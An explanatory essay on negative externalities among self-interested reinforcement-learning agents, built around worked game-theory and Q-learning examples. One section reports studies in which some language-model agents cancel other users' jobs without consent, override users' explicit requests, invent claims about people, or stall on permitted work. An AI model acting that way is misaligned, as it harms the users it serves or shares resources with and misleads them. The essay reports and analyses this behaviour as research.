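# Negative externalities among self-interested learning agents, and their correction by shaping costs or rewards

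## Agents, costs, equilibrium and learned values

Multi-agent reinforcement learning is the study of programs, called agents, that learn by trial and error in a shared environment. Each agent repeatedly picks an action, receives a score for the result, and adjusts its later choices. If the score reflects only what happens to the agent itself, then harm to other agents, which economists call a negative externality, has no influence on what the agent learns to do. Economists have long proposed taxing such harm in markets, and an engineer can copy this remedy by adding a term to the agent's score. To judge the remedy, we need a few definitions from game theory, which describes how agents choose, and from reinforcement learning, which describes how they learn the effect of their choices on their scores.

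Agents here try to minimize a cost. In most machine-learning papers they maximize a reward instead, but the two differ only in sign, so a cost of 4 is a reward of −4. *A Microscopic Epidemic Model and Pandemic Prediction Using Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning* (Liu, 2020) uses costs throughout because each agent is trying to avoid both infection and the burden of staying at home. An agent's private cost is the cost that falls on the agent itself. An agent is self-interested if its objective contains only its private cost.

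### Equilibrium and optimum in one table

Suppose two agents, A and B, each run a server on a shared network. Each can either protect (install a filter on its server) or skip. A filter costs its owner 2. A server without a filter sends out junk traffic that costs the other agent 4, and the other agent's own filter stops only a quarter of that, leaving 3. These are the costs per round, with A's cost written before B's:

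| | B protects | B skips |
|---|---|---|
| **A protects** | 2, 2 | 5, 0 |
| **A skips** | 0, 5 | 4, 4 |

An agent's best response is the action with the lowest private cost, given what the others do. If B protects, A's private cost is 2 if it protects and 0 if it skips. If B skips, A's private cost is 5 if it protects and 4 if it skips. So A's best response is to skip in both cases, and B's best response is also to skip because the table is symmetric.

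A Nash equilibrium is a combination of actions in which each agent's action is a best response to the others', meaning that no agent can lower its own cost by changing its action alone. The only equilibrium in this table is for both agents to skip. Garrido-Merchán (2026), in *When Is a Game a Markov Decision Process?*, does the same check by hand for the prisoner's dilemma, which is the same game as the server table. Subtracting every cost from 5 gives the usual rewards: 3 each if both cooperate (protect), 1 each if both defect (skip), and 5 for a lone defector and 0 for the agent it exploits.

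The social cost of an outcome is the sum of all the agents' private costs. It is 4 if both protect, 5 if only one does, and 8 if neither does. The social optimum is the combination with the lowest social cost, so here it is for both to protect. The equilibrium costs twice as much as the optimum, and each agent is individually worse off there too, paying 4 where it could pay 2. But the optimum doesn't hold together. Starting from it, A can save 2 by dropping its filter, and the fact that this raises B's cost from 2 to 5 appears nowhere in A's calculation. (Adding costs up in this way assumes that a unit of cost to A matters exactly as much as a unit to B. That is a choice the modeller makes.)

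The equilibrium can also be the optimum. Suppose an unfiltered server also broke down often enough to cost its own owner another 3 per round. Skipping would then cost A 3 if B protects and 7 if B skips, while protecting would cost it 2 and 5, respectively. Both agents would therefore protect out of self-interest, without any correction.

John Nash proved in 1950 that every game with finitely many agents and actions has at least one equilibrium, provided that agents may randomise. Without randomising, a game may have none. In matching pennies, one agent wants the two coins to match and the other wants them to differ, so whichever sides they choose, one of them wants to switch. The only equilibrium is for each to choose heads or tails at random with equal probability. A game can also have several equilibria with very different social costs, and *Multi-agent cooperation through learning-aware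 policy gradients* (2024) points out that an equilibrium can be arbitrarily bad. Equilibria are also hard to compute. The textbook-style overview *Reinforcement Learning* (2024) classifies the general problem as PPAD-complete, which means that there is probably no efficient algorithm that works for every game.

### Learning what an action costs

The table gives A every number in advance. A learning agent has to estimate those numbers from the costs it actually pays, and the standard method for small problems is Q-learning. It needs four terms:

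- The *state* $s$ is what the agent can observe about its situation before it acts.
- The *action* $a$ is what it then does.
- The *discount factor* $\gamma$, between 0 and 1, is the weight the agent puts on a cost that arrives one step later. At $\gamma = 0.5$, paying 4 in every round forever adds up to 4 + 2 + 1 + … = 8. At $\gamma = 0$ only the present round counts.
- The *Q-value* $Q(s,a)$ is the agent's current estimate of the total discounted cost of taking action $a$ in state $s$ and choosing the cheapest-looking actions after that.

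Once the agent has acted, it observes the cost $l$ and the new state $s'$, and it revises a single entry of its table of Q-values. In the form that Liu uses for costs, the revision is

$$Q(s,a) \leftarrow Q(s,a) + \eta\left[\,l + \gamma \min_{a'} Q(s',a') - Q(s,a)\right].$$

The first two terms in the bracket make up a fresh estimate: the cost just paid, plus the discounted cost of carrying on from the new state as cheaply as the agent knows how. Subtracting the old estimate gives the temporal-difference error. The learning rate $\eta$ sets how much of that error the agent corrects in one go. (The version for rewards has a maximum where this one has a minimum.)

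Here is one update on the server example. Let the state be what B did in the previous round, and suppose A currently holds these Q-values:

| State | Protect | Skip |
|---|---|---|
| B protected last round | 4 | 2 |
| B skipped last round | 9 | 8 |

B protected last round, so A uses the top row and skips, because 2 is less than 4. B also skips this round. A incurs a cost of 4 and moves to the bottom row, where the lowest entry is 8. With $\gamma = 0.5$, the new estimate is 4 + 0.5 × 8 = 8, and the temporal-difference error is 8 − 2 = 6. With $\eta = 0.4$, the new Q-value for skipping is 2 + 0.4 × 6 = 4.4.

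That is now higher than the 4 for protecting, so A will protect the next time it is in this state, even though protecting would have been worse in the round just played, with a cost of 5 instead of 4. This happens because the update corrects only the entry for the action taken. The 4 for protecting comes from earlier rounds, when B protected more often, and has not been revised since.

Learning agents explore to correct stale entries like this one. An agent that always takes the action with the lowest estimated cost may never find out that another entry is wrong. Under the common epsilon-greedy rule, the agent takes that action with probability $1-\varepsilon$ and picks uniformly at random with probability $\varepsilon$. With two actions and $\varepsilon = 0.1$, it takes the action with the higher estimated cost in about one round out of twenty. Liu lowers $\varepsilon$ from 0.5 to zero over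 200 training episodes, and also interprets the random moves as a crude model of people's limited rationality.

### Several learners at once

The simplest way to train several agents is independent learning, in which each agent runs its own Q-learning and treats the others as part of the environment. According to Garrido-Merchán, this is sound when the other agents keep to fixed policies (rules that give the probability of each action in each state). The remaining agent then faces an ordinary single-agent problem, whose solution is a best response to the others. Q-learning is guaranteed to converge on such problems, given enough exploration. But the guarantee assumes a fixed environment, and the environment changes while the other agents are learning.

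The server table shows how large the shift can be. If B protects with probability $p$, A's expected cost in a single round is $5 - 3p$ for protecting and $4 - 4p$ for skipping. If $p$ is 0.9 early in training, protecting costs A 2.3 and skipping costs 0.4. If B later learns to skip and $p$ falls to 0.1, protecting costs 4.7 and skipping costs 3.6. A's cost of skipping has risen ninefold without any change in A's behavior. Skipping is cheaper at every value of $p$, but A updates its estimate for only one action at a time. If its estimate for protecting dates from the early rounds (2.3) and its estimate for skipping is up to date (3.6), it will protect.

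Independent learners sometimes end up at the equilibrium. *Kant-Q* (2026) proposes a different learning rule and uses ordinary independent Q-learners as a comparison. The Q-learners played the same prisoner's dilemma for 300,000 steps, with $\varepsilon = 0.5$ and five random seeds. They learned to always defect and earned 1 per round, which corresponds to the cost of 4 in the server table.

Goll, Heitzig and Barfuss (2025), in *Deterministic Model of Incremental Multi-Agent Boltzmann Q-Learning*, studied two Q-learners on these same payoffs, using a smoother exploration rule in which an action becomes gradually more likely as its estimated value improves. Under some conditions the agents went through a temporary phase of cooperation that lasted long enough to look stable. To show that this phase ends, the paper's mathematical model of the learning process has to track how often each agent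 updates each action, the same feature that produced the stale entry above. When Goll and colleagues raised the discount factor, the agents' policies cycled instead of converging, even though the game has only two actions and a single equilibrium.

A third pattern comes from Geng, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Learning to cooperate in a changing world*. They analysed the donation game, in which an agent can pay a cost $c$ to give the other agent a larger benefit $b$. If the game is played once, with no memory of earlier rounds, mutual defection is the only equilibrium. Yet epsilon-greedy Q-learners that start with optimistic enough Q-values can settle into cooperating most of the time, as long as

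$$\varepsilon < 1 - \sqrt{c/b}.$$

With $b = 4$ and $c = 1$, that means any exploration rate below one half. Geng and colleagues attribute this to insufficient exploration and biased estimates, since defecting remains more profitable throughout. This makes remedies harder to test, because a group of learners can show a low social cost even though their incentives have not improved, and a little more exploration would raise that cost.

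Better algorithms can help agents reach an equilibrium, but not in every case. Garrido-Merchán describes a theorem, proved by Sergiu Hart and Andreu Mas-Colell in 2003, about rules by which each agent adjusts its behaviour smoothly, using only its own payoffs and everyone's current play, with no memory and no randomness. No such rule converges to a Nash equilibrium in every game. Hart and Mas-Colell showed in 2006 that two rounds of memory plus some randomness are enough for play to converge in games that have an equilibrium in which no agent randomises. Letting the agents see more doesn't guarantee convergence either. Nash-Q, an algorithm from 2003, computes an equilibrium of the estimated game at every update, and according to *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning For Economics* (2026) it can diverge when there are several equilibria and the agents pick different ones.

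The guarantees that exist depend on the structure of the game. *Soft Decentralized Expected SARSA* (2026) gives a learning rule that reaches an equilibrium among epsilon-greedy policies in weakly acyclic games. In these games, from any starting point, some sequence of best responses, with one agent moving at a time, ends in an equilibrium. The server game is weakly acyclic. If both agents start out protecting, A can drop its filter, then B can drop its own, and neither can do better by changing again. Matching pennies is not weakly acyclic if agents must choose heads or tails rather than randomize, because the best responses cycle without reaching an equilibrium.

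### What "self-interested" does and does not imply

"Self-interested" describes what is in an agent's objective and doesn't imply malice. Changing all of B's costs in the server table to any other numbers would leave A's best responses unchanged. A malicious agent would react to the change, and would accept some cost of its own to raise B's. The two motives are easy to confuse in a zero-sum game such as chess, where one side's gain is the other's loss, so helping oneself hurts the opponent. The server game is not zero-sum, because A and B would both gain if both protected.

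A self-interested agent can know how much harm it does to others. The agents in Liu's epidemic model know one another's cost functions and can see who is infected. An infected agent in that model stays infected, so its cost depends only on its own level of activity, and it chooses the level that is best for itself. It could calculate exactly how much this harms the healthy agents, but doing so would not change its choice, because its objective includes no term for them.

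Self-interested agents can be considerate when it benefits them. When Geng and colleagues let agents remember the previous round of the donation game, cooperation could become a true equilibrium of the learning process. One policy that sustains it is "win-stay, lose-shift": cooperate if both agents did the same thing last round, and defect if they did different things. It is stable when $\gamma > c/(b-c)$, so with $b = 4$ and $c = 1$ the discount factor has to exceed one third. Under this policy, an agent that harms its partner raises its own private cost, because the partner reacts in the next round. Where the injured party cannot react, or the agent gives the future too little weight, a designer has to add a term for the harm to the agent's private cost. The result is called a shaped cost.

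## What counts as a negative externality

A negative externality is harm that an agent's action does to others and that the agent's own cost does not include. In the usual example, a polluter considers only the direct cost of production and the profit from it, not the cost to the people the pollution harms (IMF, 2010). *LOPT* (Hua, Gao and colleagues, 2023) applies this idea to learning agents by replacing a firm's profit with an agent's reward. In that paper, an externality occurs whenever an agent's actions affect others in ways that its own reward does not reflect. Reward is counted over the long run, so the definition includes harm that arrives many steps after the action.

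If an actor loses something as a result of the harm it causes, for instance because the injured agent retaliates, only the harm in excess of that loss counts as a negative externality.

### Measuring the harm of one more unit

How much harm an action does usually depends on how much of it the agent is already doing, so economists measure externalities at the margin, for one small extra step. Maheshwari, Kulkarni and colleagues (2025), in *Adaptive Incentive Design with Learning Agents*, define the externality of agent $i$ as

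$$e_i = \frac{\partial C}{\partial x_i} - \frac{\partial c_i}{\partial x_i}.$$

Here $x_i$ is how much agent $i$ does, $C$ is the social cost and $c_i$ is agent $i$'s private cost. The formula is marginal social cost minus marginal private cost. If the social cost is the sum of the private costs, agent $i$'s own cost cancels, leaving the rate at which agent $i$'s action raises everyone else's costs.

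In the server game the choices are all-or-nothing, so we can calculate the externality by subtracting instead of differentiating. When B protects and A drops its filter, the social cost rises by 1 (from 4 to 5) while A's private cost falls by 2. The externality is 1 − (−2) = 3, which is the rise in B's cost from 2 to 5.

Sometimes a designer can calculate the externality without knowing anyone's private costs. Maheshwari and colleagues give the example of an energy system in which each user's private cost depends only on that user's own consumption, and the social cost is the sum of these private costs plus a public cost that depends on everyone's consumption. The private costs cancel, so the externality is just the marginal public cost.

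### A polluting firm and its neighbor

*Learning to Mitigate Externalities* (Scheid, Capitaine and colleagues, 2024) illustrates the problem with two firms. Both sell a good at a fixed price, and each unit the upstream firm makes harms the downstream firm by a fixed amount. Suppose the price is 10, making $q$ units costs $q^2/2$, and the harm is 4 per unit.

The upstream firm's profit is $10q - q^2/2$. An extra unit brings in 10 and costs about $q$ to make, so the firm makes 10 units. If it had to count the harm of 4 that each unit causes, it would expand only while $10 - q$ was more than 4, and would stop at 6.

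| Upstream output | Upstream profit | Harm to downstream firm | Profit minus harm |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 18 | 8 | 10 |
| 6 | 42 | 24 | 18 |
| 10 | 50 | 40 | 10 |

The last four units add 8 to the upstream firm's profit and 16 to its neighbor's losses, so the externality costs the two firms 8 between them. The optimum still includes harm of 24, because the first six units earn more than the damage they do. Closing the upstream firm would bring the last column to zero, which is worse than leaving the firm alone.

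(Scheid and colleagues print the condition for the optimum as marginal cost minus harm equals price, which would give 14 units. This is a sign slip. Marginal cost should equal price *minus* harm, and their text correctly says that the firm produces less at the optimum.)

Unlike in the server game, the optimum here doesn't benefit everyone. Cutting output from 10 to 6 costs the upstream firm 8, so it would agree only if someone paid it. The downstream firm gains 16, so it could afford to pay.

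Better learning doesn't correct the externality, because the better the upstream firm learns, the more reliably it makes 10 units. Scheid and colleagues also study firms that must learn their profits by trial and error. They assume the upstream firm is a no-regret learner, meaning its average loss against its best fixed action goes to zero over time. They prove that if this best action is unique and conflicts with the social optimum, the total loss of welfare grows in proportion to the number of rounds. With the numbers above, that is about 8 per round, or 8,000 over 1,000 rounds, even if each firm learns its own interests perfectly well.

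### Losses with other causes

The table also shows how easily a measure of externality can pick up plain error. Hua and colleagues measure an agent's externality as the fall in everyone's total reward when that agent departs from the optimum and all the others stay there:

$$E^i = Q^*(s, \mathbf{a}^*) - Q(s, \mathbf{a}^*_{-i}, a_i).$$

The first term is the total discounted reward, starting from state $s$, when everyone takes the optimal actions $\mathbf{a}^*$. The second is the total when agent $i$ takes action $a_i$ instead. The difference is 18 − 10 = 8 for an upstream firm that makes 10 units. It is also 8 for a firm that makes only 2 units by mistake, even though that firm *helps* its neighbor: compared with the optimum, it gives up 24 of its own profit and saves the downstream firm 16. The measure captures the whole social loss from a deviation, regardless of who bears it. To isolate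 the externality, we need to count only the change for the others. The distinction matters for the remedy, because a firm that underproduces by mistake already has its own reasons to learn better, although here learning would take it past the optimal 6 units to 10.

Coordination failure is harder to separate from a negative externality, because it can also leave agents stuck at a bad equilibrium. Suppose two agents each choose between an old and a new message format. Each agent's cost is 1 if both use the new format, 3 if both use the old one, and 5 if they differ. If both use the old format, neither can gain by switching alone, and the social cost is 6 when it could be 2. Each agent's choice affects the other's cost, so the marginal formula gives a nonzero value. But if both agents used the new format, neither would want to switch back. They need a way to switch together, and an announcement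 might be enough. In the server game, an announcement would achieve nothing, since each agent gains by dropping its filter whatever the other does.

In a pure conflict such as matching pennies, the social cost is the same in every outcome, so there is no social loss to correct. Charging each agent for the harm it does to the other would make its shaped cost constant too, so it would have no reason to prefer heads or tails.

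Finally, some losses reach others through prices. Suppose a new seller enters the two firms' market and the price falls from 10 to 9. A firm that still sells 10 units takes in 10 less, but its buyers also pay 10 less, so the two changes cancel in the social cost. *A Tale of Two Externalities* notes that economists since Jacob Viner have called such effects pecuniary externalities and contrasted them with technical ones like pollution. The textbook chapter *14.2 Externalities* excludes pecuniary effects from its definition of an externality. So does the economist Jean-Jacques Laffont, whose definition, quoted by the Cato Institute, requires that the effect does "not work through the price system".

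Writing on AI agents sometimes uses a looser definition. *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* (2026) describes an agent that places an order for its user, and lists both a rival's changed revenue and the risk to workers from a safety-critical part as effects on outsiders. Under the stricter definition, only the risk to workers is an externality. An engineer can make the same mistake by adding up the selling agents' costs and leaving out the buyers. Ordinary competition then looks like harm, and a charge based on that sum would penalize agents for cutting prices.

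### Could one agent do better alone?

In both the server game and the two-firm example, no agent can lower its own cost by acting differently alone. This suggests testing a real system by checking whether any agent could lower its private cost by changing its current action while the others keep theirs fixed. If one could, the agents are not at a Nash equilibrium, and externality doesn't fully explain their losses, because at least one agent is failing to serve its own interests. If none could, it's still worth checking for a coordination failure by asking whether the agents would stay at the optimum once they reached it.

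The test has a clear result in an experiment by Ezaki, Imura and Nishinari (2026), reported in *Warned alike, AI agents avoid the less-crowded road while people take it*. Fifty agents, each a separate call to the language model GPT-5.4-mini, chose between two identical roads every round. A road with $n$ drivers took $20 + 80n/50$ minutes, so each extra driver added 1.6 minutes for everyone on it. An even split takes 60 minutes and is both the equilibrium and the optimum.

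When a daily tip named the road that had been less crowded the day before, the average trip took 64 minutes. Ezaki and colleagues then added one sentence warning that many drivers would see the same tip and might crowd that road. The average rose to 95 minutes, with about 96% of the agents on the same road. They stayed there even when the runs were extended from 60 rounds to 100.

With 47 drivers on one road and 3 on the other, a driver on the crowded road takes 95.2 minutes. If that driver alone switched roads, the trip would take 26.4 minutes, about 69 minutes less, so Ezaki and colleagues conclude that this split is not a Nash equilibrium.

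Drivers in this game impose an externality because they slow down others on the same road. A driver who moves from the crowded road to the emptier one saves the 46 drivers left behind 1.6 minutes each and delays the 3 on the other road by 1.6 minutes each, for a net benefit to others of 69 minutes. The driver also saves 69 minutes itself, so switching is already in its own interest. Charging drivers for the delay they cause would double the gain from switching to about 138 minutes, but these agents were already failing to switch when it would save them 69.

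The more likely cause is a bad forecast that all the agents share. In a sample of 2,750 stated reasons from one run, 89% mentioned other drivers switching or crowding a road, though a model's stated reasons may not reflect how it reached its choice. If the agents are all copies of one model reading the same message, and each stays put because it expects the others to move, none of them moves.

Two other results fit this explanation. Groups of 20 people who all received the same tip and warning averaged 62 minutes, with some people consistently following the tip and others consistently avoiding it. A little variety among the agents also reduced travel times, which a charge would have struggled to do. Groups of 20 agents averaged 65 minutes when only 5 received the warning and the rest saw plain travel times, compared with 71 when nobody received the warning and 95 when everybody did.

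It is less clear how far this generalizes. The warning added only 3 to 5 minutes for Claude Haiku 4.5 and Gemini 3.5 Flash, and GPT-5.4-mini did much better with reasoning on (70 to 75 minutes). But GPT-6 Luna agents, a newer model at its default reasoning setting, crowded onto one road even without the warning. All the prompts also included an instruction to consider how others might react, which may have encouraged the second-guessing.

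*Groups of AI agents underuse resources despite shared evidence of increased capacity* (Ezaki, Imura and Nishinari, 2026), by the same team, describes a similar failure without any warning. Nine agents with one job each chose between server A, which could finish six jobs, and server B, which could finish two. Once they learned that A had recovered from an outage, all nine Claude Haiku 5.5 agents chose A and left B idle. If one agent had chosen B instead, its chance of success would have risen from 6/9 to 1.

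### Separate agents for separate users

*Worse Together* (Paliskara, Namchittai and Lampinen, 2026) studies a messier case, in which several people's AI agents share a resource such as a computing budget or a clinic's calendar. It compares a team of agents that each serve one user with a coordinator, a single agent that serves everyone. On the computing budget, teams of Claude Opus 5 agents that could message one another achieved 30% of the best possible value, while the coordinator achieved 64%. For Claude Sonnet 5, the figures were 12% and 32%.

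Externality is only one possible explanation for this gap. The coordinator's objective covers all the users and a team agent's covers only one, but the coordinator also sees every request in one place and has nobody to negotiate with. Better instructions can also greatly improve a team's results. In the clinic, Paliskara and colleagues told the agents to book urgent patients the same day, to do so before ending the call, and to act on information from relatives. The success rate of Opus 5 teams rose from 70.5% to 95.3%, above the coordinator's 84.3% (the coordinator did not get these instructions), even though each agent still served a single user. So it makes more sense to classify the agents' behaviors one at a time than to attribute the whole gap to externality.

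**Stalling.** As teams on the computing budget grew from four agents to sixteen, the share of Sonnet 5 agents that ever took an action fell from 66% to 10%. One scenario has enough detail to apply the test. Four users have jobs that need 288 million tokens (the units of text counted against the budget), but the budget is 100 million. All the jobs start automatically, and at their planned speed they use up the budget in a little over five hours. One user, Nadia, has 40 jobs that need 15 hours each, so none of hers finish if every agent stalls. But if her agent assigns ten workers to a job instead of one, the job takes 90 minutes and finishes well before the budget runs out. Nadia's agent can therefore do better for her by acting alone, so when it stalls, it fails to pursue her interests.

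Fixing it might expose an externality, though. Every token that Nadia's jobs use is unavailable to the other users, and four alert agents, each speeding up its own jobs, would use up the shared budget even faster.

**Overriding others.** Any agent on the computing budget could cancel any job, and the only penalty was a line in the log. Agents built on GPT and Qwen models killed or scaled down other users' jobs without consent 3.9 to 7.1 times per episode, while Sonnet 5 agents did so 0.59 times and Opus 5 agents never did. This is the clearest externality of the three behaviors, because the owner loses the job while the agent that cancels it frees up budget for its own user. But episodes with such interference usually scored higher than episodes of the same scenario without it, plausibly because cancelling a routine job makes room for a more valuable one. The marginal formula sets the owner's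 loss against any gains to other users, whereas a count of cancelled jobs would overstate the social loss.

Overrides were also common when personal assistants shared a food order or a trip booking. Between 65% and 77% of team episodes, depending on the model, had at least one edit that went against a user's explicit request. The cause of these overrides is less clear. In one scenario, four colleagues share a $92 dinner budget, and Darius, who has celiac disease, asks for two cheap gluten-free side dishes so that the others can eat properly. Another agent imposes an externality if it deletes his sides to afford a better main course for its own user. But if it orders him the expensive dish he declined, in an attempt to help him, it is making an error, because this leaves less money for its own user as well.

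The counts don't separate these cases, but missed messages explain at least some of the ignored requests. The agent that placed the order had nearly always been sent the request, but had it in view only 47–67% of the time. Paliskara and colleagues reran failed Opus 5 episodes with a rule that blocked checkout until the agent had read its messages. The team of agents then honored the request in 73% of them, compared with 46% when the episodes were rerun without the rule.

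In 58% of Opus 5 episodes and 53% of Sonnet 5 episodes with shared orders or bookings, an agent stated something about a person that none of its information supported. A false claim is an externality if it benefits the speaker's own user and leaves another user worse off, such as an invented allergy that secures a bigger share of the budget. If the speaker's user gains nothing, the claim is an error, and a charge based on harm would be an indirect way to fix it. Paliskara and colleagues had another model judge whether each claim had support, but not who benefited, so the figures don't show how many claims were self-serving. The study also doesn't establish that fabrications or overrides caused the teams' worse results.

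## Why self-interested agents protect others too little

In the server game, a filter costs A 2 per round. It saves B 3 or 4, depending on whether B has a filter of its own, but it saves A at most 1, so A does without. The reasoning behind this example rests on four premises:

1. Protecting others costs the agent something.
2. At least part of the benefit goes to the others.
3. Nothing passes that part of the benefit back to the agent.
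4. The agent weighs only its own cost.

If all four hold, an agent protects only when its own share of the benefit exceeds the cost. Write $c$ for the cost of protecting, $b_{\text{own}}$ for the agent's own benefit and $b_{\text{others}}$ for everyone else's. Agents protect too little when

$$b_{\text{own}} < c < b_{\text{own}} + b_{\text{others}}.$$

If the cost is below this range, the agent protects out of self-interest, as the owner of a server that breaks down without a filter would. If the cost is above it, protection costs more than it is worth to everyone combined, so going without it causes no social loss. The premises therefore don't imply that self-interested agents always protect too little.

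### Do the premises hold?

Whether an agent invests in protection depends on its net cost. Kunreuther and Heal (2002) point out in *Interdependent Security* that many people buy security partly to worry less, and this relief offsets some of the price. A program gets no such relief unless someone writes it into its objective.

The share of the benefit that goes to others varies widely. LoJack, a hidden device for recovering stolen cars, helps to protect every car in the area because thieves can't tell which cars have one. Kunreuther and Heal cite an estimate by Ian Ayres and Steven Levitt that LoJack owners receive less than 10% of the total benefit. A burglar alarm with a sign outside instead shifts risk to the neighbors. If a thief picks one of ten houses at random, an alarm cuts its owner's risk from 10% to zero, but the thief then picks among the other nine houses, whose risk rises from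 10% to 11.1% each. There is still one burglary, so the neighbors' combined risk rises by the same 10 percentage points that the owner's risk falls.

When protection diverts harm in this way, agents may invest too much in it. *Strategic Investment in Protection in Networked Systems* (Leduc and Momot, 2017) cites 2016 work by Acemoglu and colleagues as showing that agents can invest too much or too little when attackers strike a network. The argument that agents invest too little applies only if protecting oneself also makes others safer.

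The easiest premise to challenge is that an agent gets nothing back for protecting others, because agents that meet repeatedly can reward and punish each other. Suppose A and B play the server game indefinitely with discount factor $\gamma$, and each keeps its filter only if neither has ever dropped one. If A keeps protecting, it loses 2 in every round, for a discounted total of $2/(1-\gamma)$. If it drops its filter, it loses nothing in that round and 4 in every later round, for a total of $4\gamma/(1-\gamma)$. A therefore loses less by protecting if $\gamma > 1/2$. The totals are 10 and 16 at $\gamma = 0.8$, so A protects, but 2.9 and 1.7 at $\gamma = 0.3$, so it drops its filter.

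Liu calls this effect of an agent's current action on what others do later "reputation". Where reputation works, the third premise is false and self-interested agents may protect each other well. But besides being patient, the agents have to meet again, and B has to find out that A dropped its filter and have some way to penalize A. In a large group, retaliation also harms agents other than A, because if B drops its own filter to punish A, B's junk traffic reaches every other server on the network. Even for two patient agents, mutual protection is only one possible outcome, because if each expects the other to skip forever, skipping is still the best response.

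Airlines have a similar problem with bombs in transferred luggage. After an explosion, it may be hard to tell which airline accepted the bag. Kunreuther and Heal suggest that the industry's association could require its members to screen luggage, and members could refuse bags from airlines that don't. This would return some of the benefit of screening to the airline that pays for it, without punishing anyone else. Ordinary insurance doesn't do this. An insurer covers its own customer's losses regardless of who caused them, so it has no reason to give a discount for protecting other companies' customers.

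The last premise is true of self-interested agents by definition, though often false of people. Kunreuther and Heal note that people may also fail to buy security because they are short-sighted or short of money. Such people would underinvest even if nobody else were at risk.

### One infected agent and three healthy ones

All four premises hold in Liu's epidemic model. In its simplest version there are four agents, and only agent 1 is infected. Each day, agent $i$ chooses an activity level $u_i$ between 0 (stay at home) and 1 (try to meet everyone). Agents $i$ and $j$ meet with probability

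$$\min(u_i, u_j),$$

so either of them can prevent the meeting by staying at home. A healthy agent that meets an infected one always catches the disease, and nobody recovers.

Under this rule, an infected agent can protect everyone at once. Suppose agent 1 chooses an activity level of 0.1 and the healthy agents choose 0.2, 0.3 and 0.4. Each healthy agent then meets agent 1 with probability 0.1, so all three have a 90% chance of staying healthy, even though one is twice as active as another. Liu also simulated 1,000 agents with preset activity levels. Cutting the activity of infected agents alone to a tenth of normal slowed the epidemic as much as cutting everyone's. (Liu adds that this requires identifying infected agents immediately, which isn't possible if they can spread the disease before showing symptoms.)

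The cost to an agent for one day is

$$l_i = x_i' + \alpha \exp\!\left(\frac{1}{u_i - 1}\right),$$

where $x_i'$ is 1 if the agent is infected the next day and 0 if it is healthy. The second term is the burden of inactivity. It is $\alpha/e$, or about $0.37\alpha$, for an agent that stays at home, and it falls to zero as activity approaches 1. The weight $\alpha$ sets how heavy this burden is compared with infection.

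Assume that agents care only about the current day's cost. Agent 1 incurs a cost of 1 for being infected whatever it does, so it minimizes its cost of inactivity by choosing $u_1 = 1$. A healthy agent then catches the disease with probability equal to its own activity level. With $\alpha = 1$, the healthy agent's expected cost is 0.64 at an activity level of one half (0.50 from infection and 0.14 from inactivity) and 0.37 if it stays at home. Liu finds that healthy agents stay at home for any $\alpha$ below 2.

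The costs for the four extreme cases, with $\alpha = 1$, are:

| Infected agent | Healthy agents | Cost to infected agent | Cost to each healthy agent | Social cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Active | At home | 1 | 0.37 | 2.10 |
| At home | Active | 1.37 | 0 | 1.37 |
| Active | Active | 1 | 1 | 4 |
| At home | At home | 1.37 | 0.37 | 2.47 |

The first row is the Nash equilibrium, with a social cost of $1 + 3\alpha/e$. The second is the social optimum, with a social cost of $1 + \alpha/e$. To reach the optimum, agent 1 would have to accept an extra cost of 0.37 so that three others could save 0.37 each. As with the polluting firm, the optimum is worse for the agent that causes the harm.

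Nobody catches the disease in the equilibrium. The loss comes entirely from the healthy agents' precautions, so a designer who counted only infections would miss it. The marginal formula for an externality can miss it too. While the healthy agents are at home, agent 1's activity doesn't affect them, so the formula gives zero. If agent 1 also stayed at home, the social cost would rise from 2.10 to 2.47.

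At the optimum, the healthy agents are out and agent 1 is not. If agent 1 joins them, it lowers its own cost by 0.37 but raises the others' cost by 3, which is the externality. The problem is not simply a coordination failure, because agent 1 would leave the optimum as soon as the group reached it.

The loss grows with the size of the population. With one infected agent among $M$, it is $(M-2)\alpha/e$, because $M-1$ healthy agents stay at home when one infected agent could do so instead. For 50 agents and $\alpha = 1$, the loss is about 17.7.

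Repeating the game would not help here. Agent 1's cost depends on the activity level it chooses, not on how many agents it meets, so the healthy agents already avoid it completely without raising its cost. Liu also trained agents to care about future costs, with $\gamma = 0.5$, and the infected ones still chose the highest activity level available. But those agents saw only their own health and the number infected, not how anyone had behaved, so the run tested the effect of patience but not of reputation. In a model where agent 1 lost something by having nobody to meet, the others could punish it by staying away.

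### Two airlines with two equilibria

An infected agent in Liu's model gains nothing by protecting others. More often, a precaution protects both the agent that takes it and those around it. Kunreuther and Heal study this case with two airlines that each decide whether to screen the bags their own passengers check in. Each airline loads bags transferred from the other without screening them.

In their example, an airline that doesn't screen has a probability $p = 0.1$ of losing a plane to a bomb in its own passengers' luggage. It also has a probability $q = 0.2$ of passing a bomb to the other airline. Losing a plane costs $L = 1000$, and screening costs $c = 95$. A second bomb does no further damage. The expected costs, with A's first, are:

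| | B screens | B doesn't screen |
|---|---|---|
| **A screens** | 95, 95 | 295, 100 |
| **A doesn't screen** | 100, 295 | 280, 280 |

If B screens, A pays 95 by screening and 100 by not screening, so it screens. If B doesn't screen, A pays 295 by screening and 280 by not screening, so it doesn't. The game therefore has two equilibria: both airlines screen, at a social cost of 190, or neither does, at a social cost of 560.

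B's decision matters because it changes what A gets for its money. If B screens, A's screening removes the only threat to A's plane and saves $pL = 100$ in expected losses. If B doesn't screen, there is a 20% chance that a bomb from B destroys the plane anyway. A's own screening then makes a difference only in the other 80% of cases, so its value falls to

$$pL(1-q) = 80.$$

It is worth paying 95 to save 100, but not to save 80. An unprotected neighbor therefore harms A both by exposing it to danger and by weakening its reason to protect itself.

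Both equilibria exist when the cost of screening lies between $pL(1-q)$ and $pL$, or between 80 and 100 in this example. (Kunreuther and Heal once print this range with its ends reversed, which no cost could satisfy. They give it correctly later in the paper, and Heal and Kunreuther (2003), in *You Only Die Once*, have it right as well.) With the other numbers unchanged, the cost of screening determines what kind of problem the airlines have:

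| Cost of screening | Equilibrium | Social optimum |
|---|---|---|
| Below 80 | Both screen | Both screen |
| 80 to 100 | Both screen, or neither does | Both screen |
| 100 to 280 | Neither screens | Both screen |
| Above 280 | Neither screens | Neither screens |

When screening costs less than 80, there is still an externality, but it doesn't change what either airline does. Between 80 and 100, the airlines risk a coordination failure, like the agents choosing a message format. Between 100 and 280, they face a prisoner's dilemma, like the server game, and an agreement to screen won't hold on its own. At a cost of 150, for example, both airlines would be better off if both screened (150 each) than if neither did (280 each). But if both screened, either could cut its own cost to 100 by stopping.

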